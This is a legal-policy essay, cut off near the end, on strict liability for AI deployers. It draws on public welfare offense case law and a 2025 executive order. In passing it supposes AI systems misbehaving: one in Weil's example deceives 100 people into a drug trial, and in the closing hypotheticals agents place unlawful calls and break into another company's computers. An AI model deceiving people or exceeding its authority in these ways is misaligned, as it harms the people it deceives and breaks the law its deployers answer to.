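# Should AI deployers be strictly liable when their systems break rules?

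## Rule violations that no person intended

Most legal rules are written on the assumption that a person will keep or break them. AI systems now drive taxis and deliver food along sidewalks, and they sometimes break rules without anyone telling them to. Courts and lawmakers must then decide whether the organization running the system should pay a penalty, and whether the state must first prove that the organization intended the violation or was careless. Under strict liability, roughly speaking, the state does not have to prove either.

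In late September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo robotaxi made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Newsday (2025) reported that the officers stopped the car, found nobody at the wheel, and did not write a ticket. They contacted the company about a "glitch" and posted on social media that their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'." The post drew more than 500 comments, many from people angry that the police had let the company off.

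The officers could not cite the car for the turn because it had no human driver. California's citations for moving violations had to go to a licensed person, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times report. Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol explained that officers can leave a parking ticket with a vehicle, but can cite only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. The obstacle was how legislators had written the rules for moving violations, and the seriousness of the turn made no difference. Since July 1, 2026, police in the state can send the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance" instead.

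### Conduct, intent and the responsibility gap

The deployer is the person or organization that puts an AI system into use, and the developer is the organization that built or trained it. Waymo both develops and deploys its cars, whereas a restaurant chain that rents delivery robots from a robotics company is only a deployer. The user is whoever takes the service or sets the task, such as a passenger in a self-driving car. A rule violation is conduct by an AI system that would break a law or regulation if a person did it.

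Criminal liability ordinarily requires what *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes as an action element and a mental element. The action element, or *actus reus*, is the conduct that makes up the offense. The mental element, or *mens rea*, is the offender's intention, knowledge or recklessness. In San Bruno, both were hard to find in any one person. A Waymo car made a prohibited turn at a light, but the car could not be the offender because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. Nobody at Waymo steered the car, and nobody has suggested that an engineer wanted the turn or knew that this car would make it at that light.

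Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, described the general difficulty in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the premise that we can justly hold a person responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do in light of them. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't.

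Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn. In one of his examples, an elevator system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The building's operator gave no bad command. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since installation and that nobody could have predicted this particular delay. Matthias argues that such errors are not defects, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. He also argues that human supervision will often be impossible or too expensive, and that society will not give the machines up. This leaves a "responsibility gap", a class of machine actions over which nobody had enough control to take the blame.

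The argument is stronger for systems that keep learning while in use. A developer that fixes a system's parameters before release and changes them only through updates has more control than Matthias's elevator maker had. Such a system is still opaque, though. Matthias pointed out that people cannot read a neural network's knowledge off its weights, so they can learn what it will do only by testing it.

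He also considered the reply that makers can predict errors statistically, but set it aside in a footnote because knowing that 97 percent of elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against a particular mistake. That seems right for blame over a single event, but less obviously right for a regulator overseeing a whole fleet. A deployer who expects one crossing in ten thousand to go wrong and sends the robots out anyway has accepted those violations in advance, without knowing where or when they will happen. Much of the disagreement over strict liability is about whether such foresight justifies a penalty.

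When a human was supervising the system, that person may be the only one held liable. An Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, but Porter and colleagues object that she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. They call someone in her position a "liability sink". A driverless taxi has no such person on board, which is one reason the question of the deployer's liability has become harder to avoid.

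### What strict liability removes

Strict liability is liability without proof of intent, knowledge or negligence on at least one element of the violation. An offense usually has several elements, and a legislature can drop the mental requirement for one while keeping it for the others. Sistare (1987), in *On the Use of Strict Liability in the Criminal Law*, gives the example of a statute against filing a false financial statement with the Secretary of State. The statute might be strict about whether the statement was false, and so convict a person who reasonably believed it was true. It might instead be strict about whether the document counted as a financial statement, or about which official received it. Sistare adds that perhaps no offense is strict on every element.

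Rules for AI systems could easily take this mixed form. For example, a law could make it an offense to knowingly operate a robot on a public street if the robot crosses against a signal. The state would have to show that the deployer knew it was running a robot there, which no deployer will deny, but not that the deployer knew about or expected the crossing. The deployer's voluntary act would be the decision to send the robot out, and liability would be strict only for what the robot then did.

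Writers use "strict liability" in a harsher and a milder sense. For Sistare, a strict liability offense is one where the defendant's claim to have taken care "will not even be heard." A clearer name for this is absolute liability, since even proof of all reasonable care is no defense. The milder version allows a due diligence defense, under which defendants escape liability by proving that they took all reasonable care to prevent the violation. Its supporters want to spare careful deployers without requiring the state to reconstruct what happened inside the company.

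Negligence and liability with a due diligence defense both depend on whether the defendant took care, but they place the burden of proof on different parties. In a negligence case, the state has to show that the defendant fell below the standard of a reasonable person or organization in its position. With a due diligence defense, the state has to prove only the violation, and the defendant has to produce the evidence of care. This difference can decide the case when the test records and driving logs are on the deployer's or developer's own servers.

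Removing the mental element from an offense still leaves the question of whose conduct broke the rule. In San Bruno, the police lacked an offender before any question of intent arose. The law's usual way of moving responsibility from one party to another is vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's conduct because of their relationship, typically an employer for an employee. In tort, the law of civil wrongs, Porter and colleagues describe it as a way of attributing any wrong rather than a wrong of its own. But the doctrine presupposes that somebody else committed the wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person. A legislature can get around this, but it has to state explicitly that the deployer answers for the system's conduct as if it were the deployer's own.

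A civil penalty is a fine that a regulator or civil court imposes without a criminal conviction. The fault requirement depends on the statute, which may impose the penalty strictly, only for negligence, or only for knowing violations. A legislature therefore chooses separately whether a penalty is civil and whether liability is strict, although the two are often mentioned together in discussions of AI.

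### Strict liability in tort

The phrase "strict liability for AI" more often refers to private lawsuits than to penalties. Tort law already has two strict regimes that might apply. Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for injuries the defect causes. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, also called ultrahazardous activities, requires no defect. It covers activities such as blasting because, as an essay in Tech Policy Press puts it, a serious risk may remain even if everyone takes reasonable care.

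The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts or legislatures to put the most capable AI systems in that second group. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, and argues that whoever does it should pay for the foreseeable harms that come from its inherent danger, however careful they were. He objects that courts ask narrow questions when they judge negligence. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Similarly, they would probably never ask whether anyone should have deployed a poorly understood AI system in the first place. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) adds punitive damages for near misses, to address the risk of catastrophes too large for any company to pay for afterwards. Suppose an AI system running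 a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each victim should collect a further $20 million. Weil concedes that this conflicts with present doctrine, under which courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. By the time of a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026), his proposal also included compulsory insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities.

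Weil's main purpose is to make AI companies bear the risks they create, and compensation is partly a means to that. But a tort claim still requires an injury, which largely determines the amount, and the money goes to the person hurt. Once the defendant pays in full, compensation law requires nothing more, even if the same thing happens again the next day. Rules, by contrast, can be enforced when no one is hurt. A legislature bans U-turns at a junction because they are dangerous on the whole, and the ban covers harmless ones too, since nobody can tell beforehand which turn will hit a cyclist. A driver who makes an illegal U-turn on an empty street has still committed a traffic violation. Porter and colleagues write that an actionable harm must have occurred before any legal liability arises, which is true of most tort law but not of traffic violations like this one.

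*An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a bill that four representatives introduced in the Rhode Island General Assembly in February, would make AI developers liable for certain injuries "regardless of the degree of care they exercised." It would apply when an AI system causes an injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it, and when neither the user nor a company that modified the system intended that conduct or negligently caused it. A court would presume that the system had the relevant mental state if a person acting the same way would have had it. A developer could avoid liability by showing that the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The bill would not cover rule violations that injure no one.

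*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, sets a far higher threshold. It would apply only to frontier developers, and only after at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It expressly exempts deployers.

Arguments against strict liability in tort apply only partly to penalties. TechNet (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told Rhode Island legislators that strict liability is typically for inherently dangerous activities and does not suit general-purpose technology. That describes tort law fairly well, but Porter and colleagues note that strict criminal liability is common in regulatory offenses, and they consider it particularly relevant to AI. A legislature could therefore fine deployers for red-light violations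 without treating delivery robots as inherently dangerous.

Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, makes a more developed objection in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article that defends negligence as the main basis for suits against developers. He imagines a model so good at teaching programming that a novice learns enough from it to break into a crypto wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, which Ramakrishnan finds implausible, partly because so much of the model's benefit goes to people other than its developer. But a person chose to commit that theft, so the example has less force against a penalty for violations that no person chose. In those cases, Ramakrishnan himself would let a suit reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when the model's behavior closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime.

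### One red light under each regime

Suppose a restaurant chain rents sidewalk robots from a robotics company to deliver lunches. A police officer sees one robot cross a street on a red light. No car has to brake, and the lunch arrives on time. The city's traffic code applies to robots and makes the deployer answer for their crossings, so the San Bruno problem does not arise. The outcome then depends on the city's liability regime.

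| Regime | What the state must prove | Defense open to the deployer | Who pays | Conviction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offense requiring *mens rea* | The crossing, plus intent, knowledge or recklessness | No such state of mind | Probably nobody | Only with that proof |
| Negligence offense | The crossing, plus a lack of reasonable care | Its care met the standard | Deployer, if careless | Yes, if careless |
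| Strict liability with a due diligence defense | The crossing | Proof that it took all reasonable care | Deployer, unless it proves its care | Yes, unless the defense succeeds |
| Absolute liability | The crossing | None based on care | Deployer | Yes |
| Vicarious liability | A violation by an employee or other agent, and the relation to the deployer | No such violation or no such relation | Deployer, for the agent's violation | Yes, if the underlying rule is criminal |
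| Civil penalty | The crossing, plus fault if the statute asks for it | Whatever the statute allows | Whoever the statute names, here the deployer | No |
| Product liability | Nothing: a victim sues and must prove a defect and an injury | No defect, or no injury | Nobody here; the maker or seller if a defect injures someone | No |
| Strict liability in tort | Nothing: a victim sues and must prove an injury from an abnormally dangerous activity | No injury, or the activity is not abnormally dangerous | Nobody here | No |

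To convict under the first regime, a prosecutor would need good evidence of recklessness, such as an email in which managers discuss robots jumping the light at this crossing and decide to keep using them. Without such evidence, neither the chain nor anyone else would be convicted.

A negligence standard would cover slightly more cases. The prosecutor might show that two residents had complained about the crossing, or that the chain had never tested the robots there in low sun. But the robotics company, not the chain, may have run the relevant tests, if anyone did, and a case can fail for lack of documents even when someone was careless. Reversing the burden of proof would make a chain liable if it rented the robots on trust and checked nothing, because it would have no evidence of care to offer. A chain that tested the route, monitored the fleet and fixed faults promptly would probably avoid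 liability. Under absolute liability, the careful chain would have to pay too, though it could still argue that the light was green or that the robot belonged to a competitor.

If a remote operator employed by the chain saw the red light and told the robot to cross, the operator committed a violation, and the chain may be vicariously liable for it. If the software made the decision alone, no person committed a wrong that ordinary vicarious liability could attribute to the chain, so the chain is liable only because the city's code treats the crossing as the chain's own act. The city could attach a civil penalty to almost any of these fault standards. The chain would pay a fine without acquiring a criminal record, and the city would usually face a lower standard of proof than in a criminal court.

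If a delivery robot crosses on red and nobody is harmed, nobody has a tort claim. That would be true even if robots did this a thousand times without hurting anyone, although a traffic regulator would want to know about that many violations. If the robot instead makes a cyclist swerve and break her wrist, she can sue. If she has to prove a defect or carelessness, the case may depend on what the robotics company knew. Her damages will depend on how serious the injury is, but the fine for crossing on red will be the same as if nobody had been hurt, unless the traffic code makes injury an aggravating factor.

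## Public welfare offenses: their history and their limits

Criminal law already has a category for violations like the robot's crossing. A public welfare offense is a regulatory offense, usually with a small penalty, that is meant to protect the public from a risky activity and does not require *mens rea*. English and American courts have developed the category since the 1840s, mostly in cases about food, drink, drugs and traffic. They have never fully agreed on its limits, and most of the disagreement concerns the size of the penalty, the disgrace of a conviction, and whether the defendant could have prevented the violation.

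### From adulterated tobacco to traffic rules

Histories of the subject usually start with *Regina v. Woodrow* (1846). An English retailer had bought adulterated tobacco, believing it was genuine, and a statute penalized any retailer who possessed such tobacco. The Court of Exchequer held him liable although he neither knew of the adulteration nor had reason to suspect it. Baron Parke, one of the judges, accepted that detecting it might take a very fine chemical analysis. But he thought excise officers could seldom prove what a dealer knew, and that requiring them to do so would harm the public more than occasionally convicting an innocent man. A dealer could also protect himself by examining his stock or getting a warranty from his supplier.

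Parke's reasoning depended on how hard knowledge was to prove and on what the dealer could have done, not on any danger to smokers, because the statute was meant to protect tax revenue. vLex's *R v Woodrow (William Alfred)* includes part of a 1968 speech in the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, that names Woodrow as an early example of its kind. The judge who gave the speech thought that convicting people of such offenses without moral guilt did not really offend "the ordinary man's sense of justice."

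Legislatures on both sides of the Atlantic passed many more such laws as industry grew. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable*, the theory was that industrialization had caused widespread harms that no tort system could adequately compensate.

Francis Bowes Sayre, a Harvard law professor, gave the offenses their American name in a 1933 article, *Public Welfare Offenses*. He sorted the decided cases into eight classes: illegal liquor sales, sales of impure food or drugs, sales of misbranded goods, narcotics violations, criminal nuisances, traffic violations, motor vehicle violations, and breaches of general police regulations for the community's safety, health or well-being. He thought the offenses had grown for two reasons. Lawmakers had become more concerned with protecting the public than with individual guilt,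 and they were using the criminal courts to enforce petty regulations, such as parking rules, in so many cases that the courts could not examine each defendant's state of mind.

Sayre also wanted to keep the category small. He proposed that courts look first at whether a statute was meant to single out wrongdoers for punishment or to regulate an activity, and then at the possible penalty. If the penalty was serious, especially if it included prison, the prosecution should have to prove a guilty mind. He wrote that exposing blameless people to possible prison sentences was "revolting to the community sense of justice."

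Singer (1989) called the label "at best, misleading", because the state justifies every criminal law as protecting the public welfare. The complaint is fair, since murder harms the public welfare more than a misbranded bottle does. A court therefore cannot use the phrase to decide which offenses may be punished without *mens rea*.

### Statutes that omit intent

In most of the American cases, judges had to decide what Congress meant when it defined a crime without mentioning a mental state. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), prosecutors charged the defendants with selling derivatives of opium and coca leaves without the order form that a 1914 narcotics law required. The trial court dismissed the indictment because it did not allege that the sellers knew what the substances were, but the Supreme Court reinstated it. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that Congress had weighed the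 injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers, and had decided that the danger was worse. Sellers therefore had to find out whether the law covered their drugs, and risked conviction if they were wrong. The offense carried up to five years in prison, far more than Sayre would have allowed.

Thirty years later the Court refused to extend this reasoning to theft. While deer hunting on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan, Joseph Morissette hauled away three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings, which he sold for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge would not let the jury consider that belief, and the jury convicted him of knowingly converting government property. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), Justice Robert Jackson wrote for the Court that stealing was an old common-law crime that had always required intent.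 Congress did not drop that requirement merely by putting the crime into a statute without mentioning intent, though the same omission in a new regulatory offense could mean that intent was not required.

Jackson then gave the fullest judicial explanation to date of why such offenses are different. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit quoted it at length in *Holdridge v. United States of America* (1960). Jackson observed that many regulatory offenses consist of neglect where the law requires care, or inaction where it imposes a duty. Most injure nobody directly but create a danger, and whether harm follows is a matter of luck. A defendant who did not intend the violation "usually is in a position to prevent it" with reasonable care. Penalties are commonly small, and a conviction does not gravely damage the defendant's reputation. Jackson added that courts had accepted all this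 with some misgiving. Because his explanation is partly empirical, much of it no longer applies if penalties grow or defendants cannot in fact prevent violations.

*Staples v. United States* (1994) addressed how far an object's danger could justify strict liability. Officers who searched Harold Staples's home found a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically. That made it a machine gun, which federal law required him to register. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically while he owned it and that he did not know it could. The trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove he knew. The offense carried up to ten years in prison.

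The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas accepted that a person who handles narcotics or hand grenades should expect strict regulation. But Americans have long owned guns lawfully, he wrote, so owning one does not put a person on notice in the same way. Cars are also dangerous and heavily regulated, yet if a car's emissions drifted above the legal limit between inspections without the owner's knowledge, Thomas doubted that a court would infer from a statute's silence that Congress wanted to imprison her. He also thought that a felony fits badly with the theory of public welfare offenses, though he did not hold that every felony requires *mens rea*.

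*Balint* remains good law after *Staples*, and the penalties in the two cases do not easily reconcile them. The defendants' activities probably explain the difference better. Balint was accused of selling narcotics, a trade in which sellers could expect to have to check what they sold, while Staples was a private owner of a common object. All three decisions concern what courts should infer when Congress leaves out the mental element, so they are much less of an obstacle to a legislature that expressly says fault is irrelevant.

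### The responsible corporate officer

The worker who packs bad food in a large company seldom decides how the warehouse operates, a problem the Supreme Court faced in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were misbranded or adulterated, and prosecutors charged the company and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody had shown that he knew of the shipments.

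The Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that Congress had placed the risk on a person who might be otherwise innocent but was "standing in responsible relation to a public danger." He reasoned that innocent buyers could not protect themselves, while people inside the business had at least some opportunity to learn of the danger. He declined to define which employees stood in that relation and left that question to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries.

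*United States v. Park* (1975) made the idea clearer. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, from Philadelphia. In late 1971, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to Park. He asked subordinates to deal with the problem. In March 1972 the inspectors again found signs of rodents. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and argued that he had to rely on dependable people to handle such things. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

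Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority that upheld the conviction, said the prosecution had to prove that the officer's position in the company gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. Officers have a duty to look for violations and to put measures in place to prevent them. They may delegate, but Park had already learned of insanitary conditions at another warehouse and had reason to know that his system was not working.

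Lawyers call this rule the responsible corporate officer doctrine, or the Park doctrine. Subject to Inquiry's *Executive Order on Overcriminalization* (2025) explains that it applies even if the officer took no part in the violation and did not know of it. In theory the officer is liable for failing to use the power he had, not for what the warehouse staff did, so this is not quite vicarious liability.

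That theory explains the one defense the Court recognized. An officer can argue that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation, since the statute does not require the objectively impossible. If he produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he did have the power. The defense is narrower than a due diligence defense, because an officer who took reasonable care may still have had the power to do more. Park, as president of Acme, plainly could have had the warehouse cleaned.

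The $250 fine made *Park* an easy case for anyone who shared Sayre's worry about penalties, but later cases have been harder. After eggs from an Iowa company caused a *Salmonella* outbreak, the owner Jack DeCoster and his son Peter pleaded guilty to the strict liability misdemeanor as responsible officers. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed the prison terms in 2016 over a dissent. Marler Blog's *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years*, by a lawyer who sues food companies, calls that decision the most important in its list of federal food prosecutions. He knows of no confirmed case since then in which a court imprisoned an officer on this theory.

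For companies, too, the penalty may be small only on paper. The food and drug statute still caps the misdemeanor fine at $1,000, but a general sentencing law lets courts impose up to twice the gain or loss from the offense. In 2024, Family Dollar pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor count over a rodent-infested distribution center and had to pay $41.675 million in fines and forfeiture, although no one had reported an outbreak. Park's offense also involved rodents, and Family Dollar's penalty was about 167,000 times as high as his.

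### When the defendant could have done nothing

English judges had been dealing since the nineteenth century with defendants who could not have avoided breaking the law. In *Sherras v. De Rutzen* (1895), a constable took off the armband that showed he was on duty and walked into a London pub. The publican assumed he was off duty and served him. A magistrate convicted the publican of supplying liquor to a constable on duty, but a higher court quashed the conviction. Justice Wright wrote that courts should presume that every offense requires *mens rea*, unless the words or the subject matter of the statute show otherwise. He observed that if the publican's knowledge did not matter, no amount of care could save him from conviction, because a constable willing to take off his armband could just as easily lie when asked whether he was on duty.

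Eleven years earlier, in *Cundy v. Le Cocq*, an English court had convicted a publican under the same licensing law for serving a drunken man, even though the publican did not realize the man was drunk. In *Lim Chin Aik v. Regina* (1962), the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Singapore and many other places in the Commonwealth, cited the two decisions as an example of cases that are hard to reconcile. Later in the judgment, it suggested a reason for the stricter decision, which is that a publican can be responsible for observing the condition of his customers.

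Lim Chin Aik moved from Malaya to Singapore in 1959 to live with his family. On May 28 of that year, a minister signed an order prohibiting him from entering. An immigration official received the order the same day, but there was no evidence that anyone published it or told Lim. The immigration law required publication only for orders against a class of people. A magistrate fined Lim $1,250, holding that the order took effect whether or not he knew of it.

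The Privy Council advised quashing the conviction. Lord Evershed accepted that strict liability often suits laws that regulate an activity for the public welfare. A seller of bad meat, for example, cannot plead ignorance, because that defense would leave bad meat on sale. But a serious social problem does not justify strict liability by itself. Strict liability must also help enforce the rule, so the defendant must be able to promote compliance in some way, such as by supervising, inspecting, improving business methods or influencing other people. Otherwise it only punishes "a luckless victim." Lim could hardly have asked every day whether a minister had signed an order against him.

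Prosecutors sometimes answer this objection by pointing out that a court can impose a nominal fine on a blameless person. Lord Evershed rejected that answer because he could not believe that a legislature would plan to deal with offenders in general that way. He seems to have been right, since reducing a fine because the defendant could not have prevented the offense does not strengthen the case for convicting him.

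*Lim Chin Aik* and *Park* protect powerless defendants in different ways. In *Lim Chin Aik*, the Privy Council reasoned that if nothing a class of people does could affect compliance, the legislature probably did not intend strict liability for them. The *Park* defense depends on whether the particular officer could have prevented the particular violation. A meat seller who inspected every carcass with the best available equipment would get little help from *Lim Chin Aik*, because sellers as a class can improve their inspections. Under *Park*, an officer in that position could at least argue that this contamination was impossible to prevent.

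In *Sweet v. Parsley* (1969), the House of Lords made the disgrace of a conviction another consideration in deciding whether an offense carries strict liability. Stephanie Sweet, a schoolteacher, let rooms in a farmhouse near Oxford and visited only occasionally. Her tenants smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for that purpose. The Lords unanimously quashed the conviction, and Lord Reid distinguished acts that are criminal in name only from truly criminal ones, which carry a stigma. The public would think badly of a teacher with a drugs conviction, however small the fine. Lord Diplock said strict liability usually applies to the regulation of potentially dangerous activities that people can choose whether to take part in. Canada's Supreme Court later went further by creating a middle category of offense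 with a due diligence defense.

In *Gammon v The Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1984), Lord Scarman drew these decisions together for the Privy Council. According to LawTeacher's *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v Attorney-General* (2019), prosecutors had charged a contractor, a project manager and a site agent with departing substantially from approved building plans in a way likely to cause injury or damage. The magistrate acquitted them because they had not known the change was material. The Privy Council held that the prosecution did not need to prove they knew this.

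Lord Scarman kept Wright's presumption of *mens rea* and said it is especially strong for "truly criminal" offenses. A statute can displace the presumption only if it does so clearly or by necessary implication, it deals with a matter of social concern such as public safety, and strict liability would be effective in encouraging "greater vigilance." The building offense carried up to three years in prison and a fine of HK$250,000, but he thought heavy penalties could be consistent with strict liability when unsafe building endangers the public. Sayre would have counted a three-year maximum as a strong reason to require *mens rea*.

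### The five factors in *Holdridge*

American courts and textbooks often organize the subject with a test from *Holdridge*. In July 1959, three pacifists climbed the fence of a missile site near Mead, Nebraska. The military removed each of them and handed him a written order not to return, and each promptly climbed back over. The trial judge refused to hear evidence about their religious and moral reasons, and the jury convicted them of re-entering a military reservation. On appeal, Judge Harry Blackmun, who later joined the Supreme Court, held that the offense, which carried a maximum penalty of a $500 fine and six months in prison, did not require criminal intent.

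Blackmun's own list is one long sentence with some overlap. *General Principles*, a textbook chapter on strict liability, reduces it to five factors that favor reading a statute without *mens rea*:

1. The offense comes from a statute and not from the common law.
2. There is an evident legislative policy that a *mens rea* requirement would undermine.
3. The standard is reasonable, and the law can properly expect people to meet it.
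4. The penalty is small.
5. A conviction does not seriously damage the offender's reputation.

The first factor concerns an offense's origins as well as its form. The charge against Morissette would fail it because, although the charge rested on a statute, the crime was theft. Having to prove a mental state makes any crime harder to prosecute, so the second factor has real force only when proof of knowledge would usually be out of reach, as Parke thought it was for tobacco dealers, or when convicting only those who knew would leave most of the danger in place. The third factor covers the concerns of *Lim Chin Aik*, since the law cannot properly expect people to meet a standard that is beyond them.

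It is unsettled how much weight each factor carries and whether an offense must satisfy all five. The offense in *Balint* fails the fourth by a wide margin, and so would the one in *Gammon*, which was decided under another country's law. According to the textbook, courts apply the factors inconsistently and their decisions are often hard to predict. Open Casebook's *Public Welfare Offenses*, a teaching page on Sayre's article, gives nearly the same list, but as a description of typical offenses rather than a test.

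*Holdridge* was also an odd case to draw a rule about innocent offenders from. The three men had a written order not to re-enter, and Blackmun noted that anyone in their position would be "definitely aware" of the prohibition. The court excluded evidence of good motives, which are rarely a defense even to crimes that require intent. The factors are useful because they gather the reasons in *Morissette*, but the facts of *Holdridge* add little support for them.

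The five factors are also a guide to interpreting statutes, not a constitutional limit on them. Blackmun concluded that a statute meeting these standards could omit intent without violating due process, and the Supreme Court has rarely intervened on constitutional grounds. It did so in *Lambert v. California* (1957), reversing the conviction of a woman who had not registered with the Los Angeles authorities as a convicted felon. She did not know she had to register, and nothing about living in the city would have alerted her to the duty. Her position was close to Lim's. Legislatures therefore have a good deal of freedom to create strict liability offenses, and the five factors are more useful for judging whether they should do so.

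### The 2025 executive order

Federal policy has recently turned against strict liability crimes. *Executive Order 14294*, which President Trump signed on May 9, 2025, objects that federal regulations fill more than 175,000 pages and that nobody knows how many crimes they contain. It calls criminal enforcement of such regulations "disfavored." It also calls strict liability offenses "generally disfavored," a phrase from a 1978 Supreme Court decision, and tells agencies to consider civil or administrative enforcement for them instead.

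The order requires each agency to publish a list of its criminal regulatory offenses, with the penalty and mental state for each, and strongly discourages prosecution of any offense not on the list. New regulations with criminal penalties should state a *mens rea* requirement for each element. A proposed strict liability crime must go through the White House review used for significant regulations. The order exempts immigration, national security and defense.

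Parts of the order go beyond restoring traditional *mens rea*. The prosecution had to prove that Staples knew his rifle could fire automatically, but not that he knew the registration law. The order says that prosecutions should focus on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful. This focus responds to the concern that citizens can be prosecuted under regulations they have never heard of, but that concern is weaker when the defendant is a company in a licensed trade. The order partly recognizes this difference. It says that before agencies refer a case to the Department of Justice, they should consider whether the defendant had specialized knowledge or a license in the industry.

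Agencies have largely published the required lists of criminal regulatory offenses. The Department of Justice (2026) listed 62 offenses on April 28, 2026, and said it would weigh the order's four referral factors (harm, gain, specialized knowledge, and awareness of illegality) when deciding whether to prosecute. HHS (2026), the federal health department, listed 26 on May 8. Fourteen belong to the FDA, and seven of those are strict liability offenses. The department said it would "evaluate alternatives" to strict liability where appropriate, but it did not repeal any offenses in the report. The Environmental Protection Agency published its list the same day, according to Liskow & Lewis' *EPA Releases Report On Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026). So did two financial regulators, according to Orrick's *CFPB and OCC release lists of criminal regulatory offenses* (2026). PolicyRisk's *CPSC Outlines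 Criminal Referrals to Curb Overcriminalization in Safety Rules* reported that the Consumer Product Safety Commission now considers whether an offense carries strict liability before it refers a case to prosecutors.

The order's practical effect is less clear. Its definition covers crimes that agencies create in their regulations, while the misdemeanor in *Dotterweich* and *Park* is in a statute. The lawyer behind Marler Blog has asked the attorney general to confirm in writing that the order does not cover that misdemeanor. He fears that several of the best-known food cases would never have led to charges under the new policy. But prosecutors have not abandoned the offense. On May 21, 2026, a year after the order, a New Jersey cheese company pleaded guilty to it over a *Listeria* outbreak and agreed to pay about $1.15 million.

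An executive order cannot repeal a statute. This one also does not apply to state law, which contains most traffic rules, so a state could still create a new strict liability traffic offense. Even for federal regulations, the order is aimed mainly at criminal punishment. An agency that follows it can seek a civil penalty without proof of fault wherever Congress has authorized one.

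## Which AI rule violations fit the category

A legislature can use Judge Blackmun's five factors to decide which AI rule violations to punish without fault. The answer differs considerably among four examples: a driverless car runs a red light, an AI system ships a misbranded drug, an AI agent (a system that carries out a many-step task by itself) places unlawful automated calls, and a group of agents breaks into another company's computers. In each example, nobody at the deployer wanted the violation, and the law treats it as the deployer's act.

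| Factor | Red light | Misbranded drug | Automated calls | Computer break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin in statute, not common law | Holds | Holds | Holds | Doubtful: close to trespass and theft |
| A policy that *mens rea* would undermine | Holds | Holds | Holds | Mostly fails |
| A standard people can meet | Holds, given some exceptions | Holds | Holds | Probably holds |
| Small penalty | Holds for each crossing | Doubtful | Holds for each call, not for millions | Fails |
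| Little damage to reputation | Holds | Doubtful | Mostly holds | Fails |

### Red lights, drug labels and robocalls

Running a red light clearly fits the category. Traffic violations were one of Sayre's eight classes of public welfare offenses, and *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) uses speeding by a self-driving car as its example of a strict liability offense. An officer can see a car run the light but not why it did, so requiring proof of knowledge would leave most violations unpunished. States already expect every newly licensed driver to stop at red lights, and a deployer can test whether its cars do so before launch and monitor them afterwards. A single ticket also costs little and carries no stigma.

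Suppose an online pharmacy's AI system, which prints labels and releases packages, puts the directions for a weak tablet on bottles of a strong one. The bottles are misbranded, and shipping them across state lines is the misdemeanor at issue in *Dotterweich* and *Park*. Hogan Lovells' *Strict liability in the age of AI* warns executives that not knowing what an AI system produced will probably help them no more than ignorance of the *Salmonella* helped the DeCosters. That is a fair reading of the law. The first three factors hold for the same reasons as in 1943, because a patient can't check the tablet and the pharmacy can have a pharmacist or a scanner compare it with the label.

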